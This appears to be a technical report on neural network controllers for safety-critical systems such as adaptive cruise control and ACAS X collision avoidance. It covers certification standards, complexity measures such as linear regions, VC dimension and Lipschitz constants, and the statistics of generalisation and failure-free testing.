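# Trade-offs among complexity, overfitting, robustness, verifiability and predictability in neural networks for safety-critical control

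## Neural network controllers and what safety approval asks of them

A neural network controller is a trained network whose output commands a physical system or selects the command. Control engineers call the physical system the *plant*; it may be a car, an aircraft or a cooling tower. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, dates the first work on such controllers to the 1960s, with a surge of interest in the 1980s and 1990s, and attributes the present revival to faster hardware, free software, large datasets and networks with many layers. A network can approximate a control law from examples when the physics is hard to write down, or replace a law that is too large to store. Its behaviour follows from thousands or millions of numbers that a training program has fitted. This is a problem for safety because the usual procedures for approving safety software assume that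 one person specified each behaviour and another can check it against the code.

### From inputs to a command

A feedforward network passes numbers through a fixed series of layers, with no path leading back. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. The usual choice in work on verified control is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. In Everett's notation, layer $l$ computes

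$$z^{(l)} = W^{(l)}x^{(l)} + b^{(l)}, \qquad x^{(l+1)} = \max(0, z^{(l)}),$$

where $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights, $b^{(l)}$ the biases, and $x^{(0)}$ is the input. The last layer skips the ReLU, so its sums are the output.

A single neuron built by hand can compute how far a car falls short of a required following gap. Suppose the car must keep a gap of at least 10 plus 1.4 times its own speed $v$ to the car in front, and let $d$ be the actual gap. A neuron with weight 1.4 on $v$, weight −1 on $d$ and bias 10 outputs $\max(0,\ 10 + 1.4v - d)$, which is the shortfall. At $v = 30.2$ and $d = 79$ the sum is −26.72, so the neuron is off and outputs 0. At the same speed and $d = 50$ it is on and outputs 2.28, which a negative weight in the next layer would turn into braking. Ordinary training does not push a network towards neurons that a reader could label like this.

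Training adjusts the network's weights, which start at random values. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the targets in the training data. Backpropagation computes how the loss would change with each weight, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The program repeats this over small batches of examples, often for thousands of passes through the data. The targets may come from recordings of drivers, an older controller or a table of computed scores. In reinforcement learning, rewards collected in simulation replace the targets. A requirement that appears in neither the loss nor the data does not influence the weights.

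A network on its own is just a function from one input to one output. In a vehicle, the output changes the plant, and the plant's new state supplies the next input. Controller and plant together form a *closed loop*. Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, write it as

$$x_{t+1} = f_{\text{plant}}(x_t, u_t), \qquad u_t = f_\theta(x_t),$$

with $x_t$ the state of the plant, $u_t$ the command and $\theta$ the weights. They separate properties of one step from properties of a whole sequence of steps. "If another aircraft approaches from the left, advise a strong right turn" concerns a single evaluation of the network. "The gap stays above the limit for five seconds" concerns many evaluations in a row and the physics between them. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance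 Systems*, regard the one-step kind as sanity checks, because passing them does not guarantee that an encounter stays safe over time.

The network's place in the control loop also matters. Some controllers take a few measured quantities, such as speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead, and return a command. An engineer can state the range of each input and what each value means physically. A perception network takes camera images or other sensor data and returns a description, such as a lane position or a list of nearby vehicles, which other software uses to steer and brake. An end-to-end network maps raw sensor data directly to driving commands.

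A colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels holds about 6.2 million numbers, but a bigger obstacle to proof is defining which images it must cover. A proof requires a precise set of inputs, such as "every gap between 79 and 100", and "every image with a pedestrian in it" is not precise enough. In 2021 Everett listed realistic perception from cameras and lidar among the open problems of closed-loop analysis. Researchers can prove things about the next two examples largely because both have few inputs.

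### A cruise controller

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which research groups run their verification tools on shared problems. One of the competition's 12 benchmarks for neural network control is an adaptive cruise controller. Its network has five inputs: the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed. It has five layers of 20 neurons and one output, the commanded acceleration, for a total of about 1,800 weights and biases. It computes a new command every 0.1 seconds.

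At the start the lead car is somewhere between positions 90 and 110, travelling at 32 to 32.2, and the controlled car is between 10 and 11, travelling at 30 to 30.2. (In metres and seconds, the natural reading, 30 is 108 km/h.) The lead car then brakes, with a commanded acceleration of −2. For the next five seconds the gap must satisfy

$$D_{\text{rel}} \geq 10 + 1.4\, v_{\text{ego}},$$

where $v_{\text{ego}}$ is the controlled car's speed. The tightest start puts the lead car at 90 and the controlled car at 11, a gap of 79. The most that the rule can demand at that moment is 10 + 1.4 × 30.2 = 52.28. Every run therefore begins with at least 26.72 to spare.

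This task is forgiving. Under the benchmark's equations of motion, a car that held a speed of 30.2 from the tightest start would still have a gap of about 67 after five seconds. A network would have to do something wrong, such as speeding up, to break the rule. The problem is a benchmark because it requires proof that the network never breaks the rule from any of infinitely many starting states.

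### ACAS X and its open stand-ins

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry TCAS, a system that interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend when a collision threatens. Its logic is a large collection of hand-written rules. In 2002, two aircraft fitted with TCAS collided over Überlingen, Germany. One crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of the system's advice to climb. TCAS had told the other crew to descend, and its rules did not reverse that advice. In *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) use the accident to argue that the design of the rules makes them brittle, and describe a successor, ACAS X, that replaces the rules with an optimised table of numbers.

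To build the table, the designers describe an encounter as a Markov decision process. This consists of states (where the two aircraft are and how they move), actions (the possible advisories), the probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ of each next state $s'$, and rewards $R(s,a)$. A near midair collision, which Julian and Kochenderfer define as separation of less than 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically, carries a large cost. An alert carries a small one, and so does a reversal of earlier advice. Dynamic programming then fills in a score $Q$ for every action in every state by repeating the update

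$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor. In flight, once a second, the system estimates the current state, looks up the scores and issues the advisory with the best one. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a web page from a Massachusetts computing centre, lists the members of the family: Xa for airliners, Xu for large unmanned aircraft, sXu for small ones and Xr for helicopters.

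The early table for vertical advisories took about 300 MB. The horizontal table for ACAS Xu is far larger because its state has seven variables: distance, bearing, relative heading, both speeds, the time until vertical separation is lost, and the previous advisory. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the raw output at hundreds of gigabytes. Reducing the number of grid points by a factor of 180 still left 600 million numbers, which took over 2 GB. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so they wanted a version under 120 MB that would run on existing ones. Decision trees of up to 100 MB gave a different advisory than the table did in more than 6% of states. Neural networks approximated the table adequately in 2.4 MB.

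The choice of loss function considerably affected how well the network reproduced the table's advisories. The best and second-best scores in a state are often close, so a network can have small errors everywhere and still rank the advisories wrongly. With ordinary squared error, the network reproduced only 72–74% of the table's turning advisories. Julian and colleagues then penalised underrating the best advisory or overrating the others more heavily, and agreement rose to 90–94%. In simulations of millions of encounters, the compressed system beat the original table on most measures, which they attribute to the network smoothing out artefacts of the grid.

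A network's agreement with its lookup table can be much worse in some states than the average suggests. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, tested five of the 45 public ACAS Xu networks, which most verification papers use. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The networks matched the table in 92–99% of states where it returns "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of states where it calls for a turn. Some of the disagreement may reflect mismatched versions, since Julian and Kochenderfer describe the networks in the early verification work as prototypes trained on an early form of the table. Even so, a single accuracy figure would have hidden the poor agreement on turns, because clear-of-conflict states fill much of the table.

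Some of the ACAS X systems were still under development and not public, so Julian and Kochenderfer released two open imitations, HorizontalCAS (HCAS) and VerticalCAS (VCAS). HCAS uses 40 small networks and VCAS uses nine. The VCAS networks compressed a 1.22 GB table to 103 KB and gave the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) compared the released versions with the published standards for the real systems.

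| Feature | Open version | Real system |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft speeds (HCAS, ACAS Xu) | both fixed at 200 ft/s | 0 to about 1,013 ft/s |
| Maximum range (HCAS, ACAS Xu) | 56,000 ft | about 85,000 ft head-on |
| Advisories (HCAS, ACAS Xu) | four turns, or clear of conflict | turns towards a target track, reversals, combined vertical and horizontal advice |
| States per subsystem (HCAS, ACAS Xu) | 53,792 | about 1.2 billion |
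| Vertical rates (VCAS, ACAS Xa) | up to 6,000 ft/min | up to 10,000 ft/min |
| States per subsystem (VCAS, ACAS Xa) | about 4.1 million | about 130 million |

Christensen and colleagues estimated the state counts for the real systems by assuming a grid about as fine as the open one. Results about HCAS apply to an encounter between two aircraft that never change speed, and only the method carries over to ACAS Xu.

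### How conventional software gets approved

In civil aviation, the main standard for airborne software is DO-178C. A safety assessment of the aircraft first ranks each function by the worst effect of its failure, and this ranking determines the software's level: A for catastrophic effects, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for none. The higher the level, the more evidence the applicant must provide. Carmakers do something similar under ISO 26262, whose four integrity levels depend on how severe the harm would be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how well a driver could control it.

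The developers write requirements for the software and refine them until a programmer can code from them directly. They trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and they trace the code back to the requirements to find functions that no requirement covers. They derive the tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests exercised. At level C the tests must execute every statement. At level B they must also exercise both outcomes of every decision, and at level A they must show that each condition in a decision can independently change its outcome. Code that no test reaches indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or code with no purpose.

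The program that evaluates the cruise controller's network can be a few dozen lines long, with loops that multiply and add, and one comparison with zero. Engineers can trace those lines to a requirement ("evaluate the network correctly") and test them to level A. A single input will run every statement and normally take the comparison both ways, because some neurons come out on and others off. That one test achieves complete coverage but doesn't show how the network will behave on the next input, which may produce a different combination of on and off neurons. A hundred ReLU neurons allow up to $2^{100}$ such combinations, about $10^{30}$, and this test exercises only one.

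Tracing behaviour to requirements also fails. The lines of code trace to a requirement, but the behaviour is in the weights, and no requirement explains why a given weight is 0.31 and not 0.29. Some of this traceability was lost before networks were used. ACAS X had already moved its logic from code into a table, and no written requirement accounts for each of the table's 600 million scores. But a table entry affects only a small region of states, and a program can check the entries one by one, whereas a single weight in a network can affect the output over a large part of the input space.

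Integrity levels still apply unchanged, because they depend on what a failure does to the aircraft or car, not on how the designers built the function. Written requirements still apply where someone can write them. Fink and colleagues distinguish functional requirements ("the temperature should stabilise around 30°C") from safety requirements ("it must never exceed 60°C"). The cruise benchmark has a clear safety requirement, but the gap rule does not determine the correct acceleration at each moment. For HCAS and VCAS, the table can serve as the requirement. Christensen and colleagues demand that the system agree with it at every grid point. Perception networks have no comparable requirement. Nobody has written a complete definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so labelled examples take the place of written requirements.

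Christensen and colleagues cite demonstrations that conventional assurance methods can work for some learned functions, including a runway sign classifier, up to level C. They consider these methods insufficient above that level.

### The conditions of use

When examples replace requirements, someone must specify which situations the examples have to cover. The *operational design domain* is the set of stated conditions under which a system is designed to work. For a car, these might be motorways, daylight and speeds up to 130 km/h. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system meets in service and those in its training data. It can occur inside the domain, for example if the domain includes rain but the training data include very little of it. Everett cites a series of studies in which small uncertainties absent from training substantially degraded a learned controller's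 performance.

For collision avoidance, researchers have specified the domain in two ways. One gives ranges for the network's inputs, such as distance and bearing; the other adds conditions such as weather, time of day and the pilot's reaction time. Christensen and colleagues treat the two as equivalent for their purposes and use the ranges, which have the advantage that a simple check detects any input outside them. But the equivalence seems doubtful for the closed loop, because a pilot who reacts slowly changes how the aircraft responds to every advisory without producing an out-of-range input.

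### Five properties and a claim

If inspecting the code cannot show whether a learned controller is safe, approval has to rest on evidence about the controller's behaviour. Authors use the relevant terms in different senses, so this report uses working definitions.

- Complexity is how elaborate a function the network computes or could compute.
- Overfitting is fitting the training data in ways that make performance on new data worse.
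- Robustness is keeping acceptable behaviour under a stated set of changes to the input, the plant or the surroundings.
- Verifiability is how far engineers can prove or refute a stated property for all inputs in a region with affordable computation.
- Predictability is how well engineers, operators or other road users can foresee what the system will do.

An approving authority would like a network that is complex enough for its task, does not overfit, and is robust, verifiable and predictable. This report tests the claim that these aims conflict. According to this claim, a network large enough for its task is prone to overfitting and too large to verify, training for robustness reduces accuracy, and a controller simple enough to predict is too simple to perform well. Such a conflict might follow from a theorem, in which case better engineering would not remove it. But it might come only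 from the amount of computation required, a shortage of data or the limits of current methods, and a certification rule based on it could then become outdated.

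## How complex a neural network is, and how to measure it

Whether a network is too big to be safe depends on the measure of size. Most people count the weights and biases, but researchers also use several other measures, and these can rank the same two networks in opposite orders.

### Parameters, depth and width

Depth is the number of layers in a network, and width is the number of neurons in a layer. A layer of $m$ neurons with $n$ inputs each has $m(n+1)$ parameters, counting weights and biases. If all five layers of the cruise controller's network are hidden layers, with the output neuron after them, the first layer has 120 parameters, the other four have 420 each and the output neuron has 21, for a total of 1,821.

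These counts are easy to compute and largely determine how long the network takes to run. Each evaluation of the cruise network needs 1,720 multiplications, 1,720 additions and 100 comparisons with zero, whatever the input.

Parameter counts determine much less about behaviour. A network with the cruise network's five inputs and a single hidden layer of 260 neurons also has 1,821 parameters, but the two networks differ on nearly every other measure.

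### Linear regions

As long as no neuron switches on or off, a ReLU network computes a linear function of its inputs plus a constant. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call a set of inputs that produce the same on-off pattern an activation region. Occasionally the network computes the same linear function on neighbouring activation regions, for example where a whole layer is off, and those regions then form a single linear region. A network therefore has at most as many linear regions as activation regions.

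Most of the $2^{100}$ patterns that a hundred neurons allow correspond to no input at all. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a flat boundary, and $m$ such boundaries cut an $n$-dimensional space into at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{m}{i} \approx \frac{m^n}{n!}$$

pieces (the approximation holds when $m$ is much larger than $n$). In a deeper network the boundaries bend where they meet the boundaries of earlier layers, which can create far more pieces. But Hanin and Rolnick proved that with random weights the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most $(Tm)^n/n!$. Here $m$ counts all the neurons, and $T$ depends on how steep the neurons' sums are and how tightly the biases cluster. Depth does not appear in the formula. They also give a heuristic argument, which their experiments support, that the average total is about $m^n/n!$ at any depth.

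For the cruise network, with 100 neurons and five inputs, this gives $100^5/120$, or about 83 million regions. That is smaller than $2^{100}$ by a factor of about $10^{22}$.

The estimate is an average, and training could in principle push a network far above it. To test this, Hanin and Rolnick trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for points in a plane, a task where having many regions helps. The formula predicts $96^2/2 = 4{,}608$ regions, and the counts stayed within a small multiple of that. Applying the result to a controller is an extrapolation, since these were small classification tasks. Counting regions is slow when there are many inputs, so Hanin and Rolnick counted them along lines and planes through the input space.

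### VC dimension

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures what an architecture could do with the best possible weights. It depends only on the sign of the network's output, which represents one of two decisions, such as "brake" or "don't brake". An architecture *shatters* a set of $N$ inputs if, for each of the $2^N$ ways to label them, some choice of weights produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the architecture shatters. Statisticians use it to calculate how many training examples guarantee that the error on those examples is close to the error on new data from the same source.

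Computing the exact value is impractical for most networks, so people use bounds. For ReLU networks, the upper bound that Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* is

$$\text{VCdim} \leq L + S\log_2\!\big(4eR\log_2(2eR)\big), \qquad R = \sum_{i=1}^{L} i\,k_i,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers including the output and $k_i$ is the number of neurons in layer $i$. To get $S$, count for each layer the parameters up to and including that layer, then add up the counts. The cruise network has $L = 6$, $S = 6{,}621$ and $R = 306$, so its VC dimension is at most about 100,000. For the network with one layer of 260 neurons the bound is about 50,000. More generally, Bartlett and colleagues show that the largest VC dimension available with $W$ parameters and $L$ layers grows roughly as $WL\log W$. At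 a fixed parameter count, depth therefore adds capacity.

The bound takes only arithmetic to evaluate, but it is the same for a well-trained controller as for one with random weights. A guarantee based on it alone would need well over 100,000 independent examples.

### Same size, different behaviour

Two networks with the same layout can behave very differently. A layer of 20 ReLUs can turn a number between 0 and 1 into a zigzag of 20 straight pieces, each running from 0 to 1 or back. Feeding the result into a second layer of the same kind gives 400 pieces, and five layers give $20^5$, or 3.2 million. The five-layer network has the same layout as the cruise controller, uses only one of its five inputs and has no weight larger than 40.

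| Measure | Five layers of 20, typical weights | Five layers of 20, zigzag weights | One layer of 260, typical weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1,821 | 1,821 | 1,821 |
| Multiplications per evaluation | 1,720 | 1,720 | 1,560 |
| Upper bound on VC dimension | about 100,000 | about 100,000 | about 50,000 |
| Activation regions | about 83 million | about 3.2 million | about 9.7 billion |
| Linear pieces along one line | about 100 | about 3.2 million | at most 261 |

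The single-layer network has over a hundred times as many regions as a typical five-layer one, but its bound on VC dimension is half as large. The zigzag network has fewer regions than a typical network with the same layout, but they all lie along one input, so a tiny change in that input can change the output from 0 to 1.

### Weight norms and the Lipschitz constant

The *Lipschitz constant* measures this sensitivity. It is the smallest $K$ for which

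$$\|f(x) - f(y)\| \leq K\,\|x - y\|$$

for all inputs $x$ and $y$ in a region. For a ReLU network over its whole input space, it is the steepest slope in any linear region. The zigzag network has a constant of 3.2 million. If the cruise controller had a constant of 0.5, a sensor error of 1 in the measured gap would change the commanded acceleration by at most 0.5.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, even with only two layers, so no known algorithm can do it in a manageable time in every case. Practical methods therefore compute bounds on the constant.

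The simplest bound comes from weight norms. The spectral norm $\|W\|_2$ of a weight matrix is the most by which it can stretch a vector, and a computer finds it quickly by repeated multiplication. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the rule for combining layers: the constant of two functions applied in turn is at most the product of their constants. ReLU itself has a constant of 1, so

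$$K \leq \prod_l \|W^{(l)}\|_2 .$$

A two-layer toy network shows how loose this can be. Let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 0.1\max(0,\ 10x_1) + \max(0,\ x_2).$$

The first layer's matrix has 10 and 1 on its diagonal, so its norm is 10. The second layer's weights are 0.1 and 1, with norm $\sqrt{1.01}$. The bound is the product of these norms, about 10.05. But the factors 10 and 0.1 cancel, so the steepest slope, where both neurons are on, is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The bound is about seven times too large because it multiplies the two layers' largest stretches, which occur in different directions. Replacing the 10 and the 0.1 with 1 leaves the function unchanged and lowers the bound to $\sqrt{2}$. Weight norms therefore depend partly on which weights the network uses to represent the function.

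The product bound's overestimate multiplies with depth. Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, for which a grid search over the inputs gives nearly the true Lipschitz constant. The product of norms was 134 at five layers, where the grid search gave 7.1, and 19,248 at ten layers, where it gave 17.1. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) found a gap for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, of about 40 orders of magnitude between the product bound and the steepest slope at sampled images.

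A better upper bound takes account of how the layers line up. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced LipSDP, which relies on the fact that a ReLU's output changes by between 0 and 1 times the change in its input. For one hidden layer, it searches for the smallest $\gamma$ and a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ with no negative entries such that

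$$\begin{bmatrix} I & -W_1^{\top}\Lambda & 0 \\ -\Lambda W_1 & 2\Lambda & -W_2^{\top} \\ 0 & -W_2 & \gamma I \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0,$$

which means that the matrix has no negative eigenvalue. Then $\sqrt{\gamma}$ is a valid bound. For the toy network, $\Lambda$ with 0.01 and 1 on its diagonal satisfies the condition at $\gamma = 2$, so LipSDP recovers the exact answer.

Sources disagree about how much computation LipSDP requires. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, say it grows exponentially with depth, while *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP as having polynomial-time guarantees. The second description fits the general theory of such optimisation problems, but both sources find the method too slow for large networks. Xu and Sivaranjani split the problem into one small problem per layer, so computation grows linearly with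 depth. They also bound the Lipschitz constant over a small ball of inputs, where many neurons never switch between active and inactive, and their bound approaches the true local slope as the ball shrinks.

Sampling a network's slopes gives a lower bound on its steepest slope, and often a close one. For a small classifier with two inputs, Khromov and Singh found that the steepest slope was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 across a million points spread over the input space, while the product bound was 389.1. They reasonably conclude that sampling better reflects a network's real behaviour. A safety argument still needs the upper bound, because sampling can miss a steeper slope.

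A loose bound can also make smoothness appear to conflict with accuracy. Engineers sometimes train a network to keep its estimated Lipschitz constant low. If the estimate is far too high, training flattens the function more than necessary, and Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, warn that this can significantly reduce accuracy. The extra flattening comes from current estimation methods, and a tighter estimate would remove the accuracy loss it causes.

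### Description length

Description length is the number of bits in the shortest program that reproduces the network's function. No algorithm can compute it in general, but the number of bits used to store the network gives an upper bound. Storing the cruise network at 32 bits per parameter takes 58,272 bits, about 7 kilobytes.

A network with a short description can still have an output that changes sharply with small changes in its input. A few lines of code can generate all the weights of the zigzag network, yet its slopes are far steeper than those of a typical trained network, whose weights cannot be generated by such a short program.

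### Matching the measure to the purpose

Operation count is the right measure for execution time. For generalisation, theorists use weight norms together with margins. The margin is the correct answer's score minus the highest score among the other answers. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten multiplies both the norm and the margins by ten without changing any decision, so the useful quantity is the ratio of norm to margin.

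Proof time depends on the number of *unstable* neurons, which are on for some inputs in the region under examination and off for others. An exact verifier may have to consider both cases for each one. The hand-built neuron for the shortfall in the following gap computes $\max(0,\ 10 + 1.4v - d)$. Over the benchmark's starting states, with speeds from 30 to 30.2 and gaps from 79 to 100, the sum inside the max lies between −48 and −26.72, so the neuron is always off and a verifier can replace it with zero. For gaps from 40 to 60 at the same speeds, the sum runs from −8 to 12.28, so the neuron is unstable. If only 10 of the cruise network's 100 neurons are unstable over some region, at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ on/off patterns remain.

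The number of unstable neurons, unlike a parameter count, depends on the region as well as the network. Counting them exactly can be hard, but bounds on each neuron's sum that are quick to compute identify many of the stable neurons.

### The case for the simplest adequate model

Engineers often argue that a safety-critical function should use the simplest model that does the job, because extra capacity brings more ways to overfit, more cases to verify, more computation and more unintended behaviour. This argument assumes that a simple model is adequate for the task and that the risks grow with model size.

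Whether a model is adequate depends on its requirements. A cruise network with every weight and bias set to zero always commands zero acceleration. It would pass the benchmark, since holding speed is enough to keep the gap, but it would be useless as a cruise controller because it could never reach a set speed.

A theorem in approximation theory shows that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, but it does not limit the number of neurons required. Along a line, a single layer of $m$ neurons produces at most $m+1$ linear pieces, so matching the zigzag network exactly would take about 3.2 million neurons instead of 100. Bartlett and colleagues review results that extend this to approximate matching. Telgarsky, for example, showed that a network with $L$ layers and a number of neurons proportional to $L$ can compute a function that a network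 with about $L^{1/3}$ layers cannot approximate without exponentially many neurons.

Few controllers need to compute functions with millions of zigzags, but some of the limits in the same review concern ordinary functions. Safran and Shamir showed that to approximate a sufficiently curved function with error $\varepsilon$, a network with a fixed number of layers needs a number of weights at least proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. If depth can grow, a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is enough. Sontag showed that two-layer networks of on-off threshold neurons cannot approximate the inverses of some continuous functions, while three-layer ones can. Controllers often have to compute inverses, working backwards from a desired motion to the command that produces it.

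The number of weights needed also depends on how smooth the required function is. To approximate a function of $d$ inputs with $n$ continuous derivatives to within an error $\varepsilon$, Yarotsky's construction needs about $(1/\varepsilon)^{d/n}$ weights, ignoring a logarithmic factor. With five inputs, halving the error multiplies the number of weights by 32 if $n = 1$ but only by 2 if $n = 5$.

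Counting the possible advisory tables gives another limit on what a small network can represent. Each HCAS subsystem assigns one of five advisories to each of 53,792 states. An arbitrary assignment takes about 125,000 bits to write down, so a network stored in 58,272 bits could not reproduce most such tables. Small networks succeed on the real table because its advisories follow a regular pattern. *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* (2022) uses VC dimension to derive related limits on how closely a network of a given size can approximate a class of functions.

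Experiments suggest that moderately sized networks are adequate for HCAS and VCAS. Christensen and colleagues trained networks with 2, 3, 5 or 7 hidden layers of 25 to 200 neurons, five times per configuration, and counted the states where each network disagreed with the table. Networks with three to five layers disagreed least often. Beyond 50 to 100 neurons per layer, the typical result hardly improved, while the spread between training runs grew considerably. Overfitting cannot explain the poorer results at seven layers, because the training data contained every state used for testing. A lack of capacity cannot explain them either, at least for ReLU networks, because the extra layers could pass their inputs through unchanged. The likely cause is that deeper networks are harder to train well with gradient descent.

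The second premise is true of execution time but unreliable for proof and generalisation. Neurons that stay on or off throughout a region add little to the difficulty of a proof, and a small network whose neurons are nearly all unstable can be harder to verify than a larger one. The difficulty also depends on how the network is written. Anderson (2024), in *Provably Robust Machine Learning through Structure-Aware Computation*, shows that a ReLU network can be rewritten as minimums and maximums of linear functions, and that verifying this form reduces to a convex problem, which a computer can solve efficiently. Since verifying ReLU networks exactly is NP-hard, the rewriting itself must take a lot of computation for some networks.

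Error on new data can fall again as networks grow past the size at which they fit the training data perfectly, an effect known as double descent. Khromov and Singh found the same pattern in the Lipschitz constant as they widened their networks, and some theorists have proposed that fitting data smoothly requires extra parameters. An engineer who removes neurons to make a controller safer may therefore increase its Lipschitz constant. Simplifying a network is easier to justify when it reduces a measure tied to a specific risk, such as the number of unstable neurons if the concern is proof time.

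## Overfitting and whether performance carries over to new situations

A network's error on its training data is easy to compute, but safety depends on its error in service. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, write the error on the training data and the expected error on new data as

$$\widehat{\mathcal L}_S(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(h(x_i),y_i),\qquad \mathcal L_{\mathcal D}(h)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\,\ell(h(x),y),$$

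where $h$ is the network, $\ell$ the loss on one example, $S$ the set of $n$ training examples and $\mathcal D$ the source they came from. The *generalisation gap* is $\mathcal L_{\mathcal D}(h)-\widehat{\mathcal L}_S(h)$.

An overfitted network has learned details specific to its training examples, such as the sensor noise in a set of recordings. More examples from the same source usually reduce the difference between its error on training data and its error on new data. They don't help with distribution shift, such as when a cruise controller trained on dry roads is used on wet ones. The controller's error on new dry-road data may still be low. More examples also don't help if training minimised the wrong quantity. The ACAS Xu networks that Julian and colleagues trained with squared error often gave the wrong turning advisory. Engineers could find this fault by counting the wrong advisories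 on the training data.

### What a test without failures proves

The most direct evidence about new data is a held-out test, on examples that played no part in training. Suppose the network fails with probability $p$ on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ passes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value that makes such a run only 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

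If a system completes 30,000 trials without a failure, the result supports a claim that its failure rate is at most one in 10,000. A claim of one in a billion requires 3 billion failure-free trials. The very long test distances quoted for self-driving cars come from the same calculation. A single failure in $n$ trials raises the limit to about $4.7/n$.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) defines a trained network's failure probability as the total probability of the inputs that the network gets wrong. A network that no longer learns always gives the same output for the same input, so the randomness comes from the inputs. If the mix of inputs in service differs from the mix in the test, the failure probability changes even though the network has not.

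Pai's example is a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows missed signs to cause a lost alert in at most 4 flights in 10,000. Pai halves this rate because an average flight passes two signs. By the $3/n$ rule, showing a rate of 2 in 10,000 takes 15,000 sign encounters without a miss. The system examines 12 consecutive images on each approach. These are nearly the same input, so a network that misses the sign in one image will probably miss it in the next. If the misses were independent and one detection in 12 were enough, the network could miss 49% of images and still meet the target, since $0.49^{12}$ is about 0.0002. Because images from the same approach are so similar, 15,000 images from a few hundred approaches are also weaker evidence than 15,000 separate encounters.

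Reusing a test set weakens the result. Take 20 candidate networks that each fail at a rate of exactly $3/n$, on unrelated inputs. Each has a 5% chance of a clean pass, so the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. An engineer who reports only the winner will claim a limit that the network doesn't meet. With $k$ candidates fixed in advance, a valid limit for whichever one passes is

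$$p \le \frac{\ln(k/0.05)}{n},$$

which is $6/n$ for 20 candidates and $9.9/n$ for a thousand. This is a modest correction. The real damage comes when engineers look at the failed cases and retrain on them. The test set has then become training data, and a clean pass on it no longer gives any such limit.

### Guarantees from the training data alone

Training is an extreme case of this reuse, because the program picks one network from a vast number by its score on a single set of examples. The formula above still applies if the number of candidates is finite. Storing the cruise controller's network takes 58,272 bits, so there are at most $2^{58{,}272}$ such networks, and $\ln k$ is about 40,400. If the network is used as a classifier that decides whether to brake, and it makes no mistakes on $n$ independent training examples, its error rate on new ones is below about $40{,}400/n$ with 95%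 confidence.

The bound from the VC dimension allows the weights to be any real numbers. It replaces the count of networks by a limit on how many different ways the architecture can label a set of examples. In a standard form for networks with no training errors, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{error} \le \frac{2}{n}\left(d\log_2\frac{2en}{d}+\log_2\frac{2}{\delta}\right),$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension. For the cruise network $d$ is at most about 100,000. The right-hand side stays above 100% until $n$ reaches 1.2 million, so up to that point the bound is *vacuous*: it excludes nothing.

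| Basis of the guarantee for the cruise network | Error-free examples needed to show an error below 1% |
|---|---|
| Held-out test | 300 |
| Stored size, 58,272 bits | 4 million |
| VC bound, if $d$ were only 1,821 (the parameter count) | 5 million |
| VC bound with $d$ = 100,000 | 280 million |

Collecting 280 million examples at ten decisions a second would take about 7,800 hours of driving, even if successive decisions were independent. The VC bound requires so many examples because it holds for every setting of the weights and every possible source of data, not only traffic.

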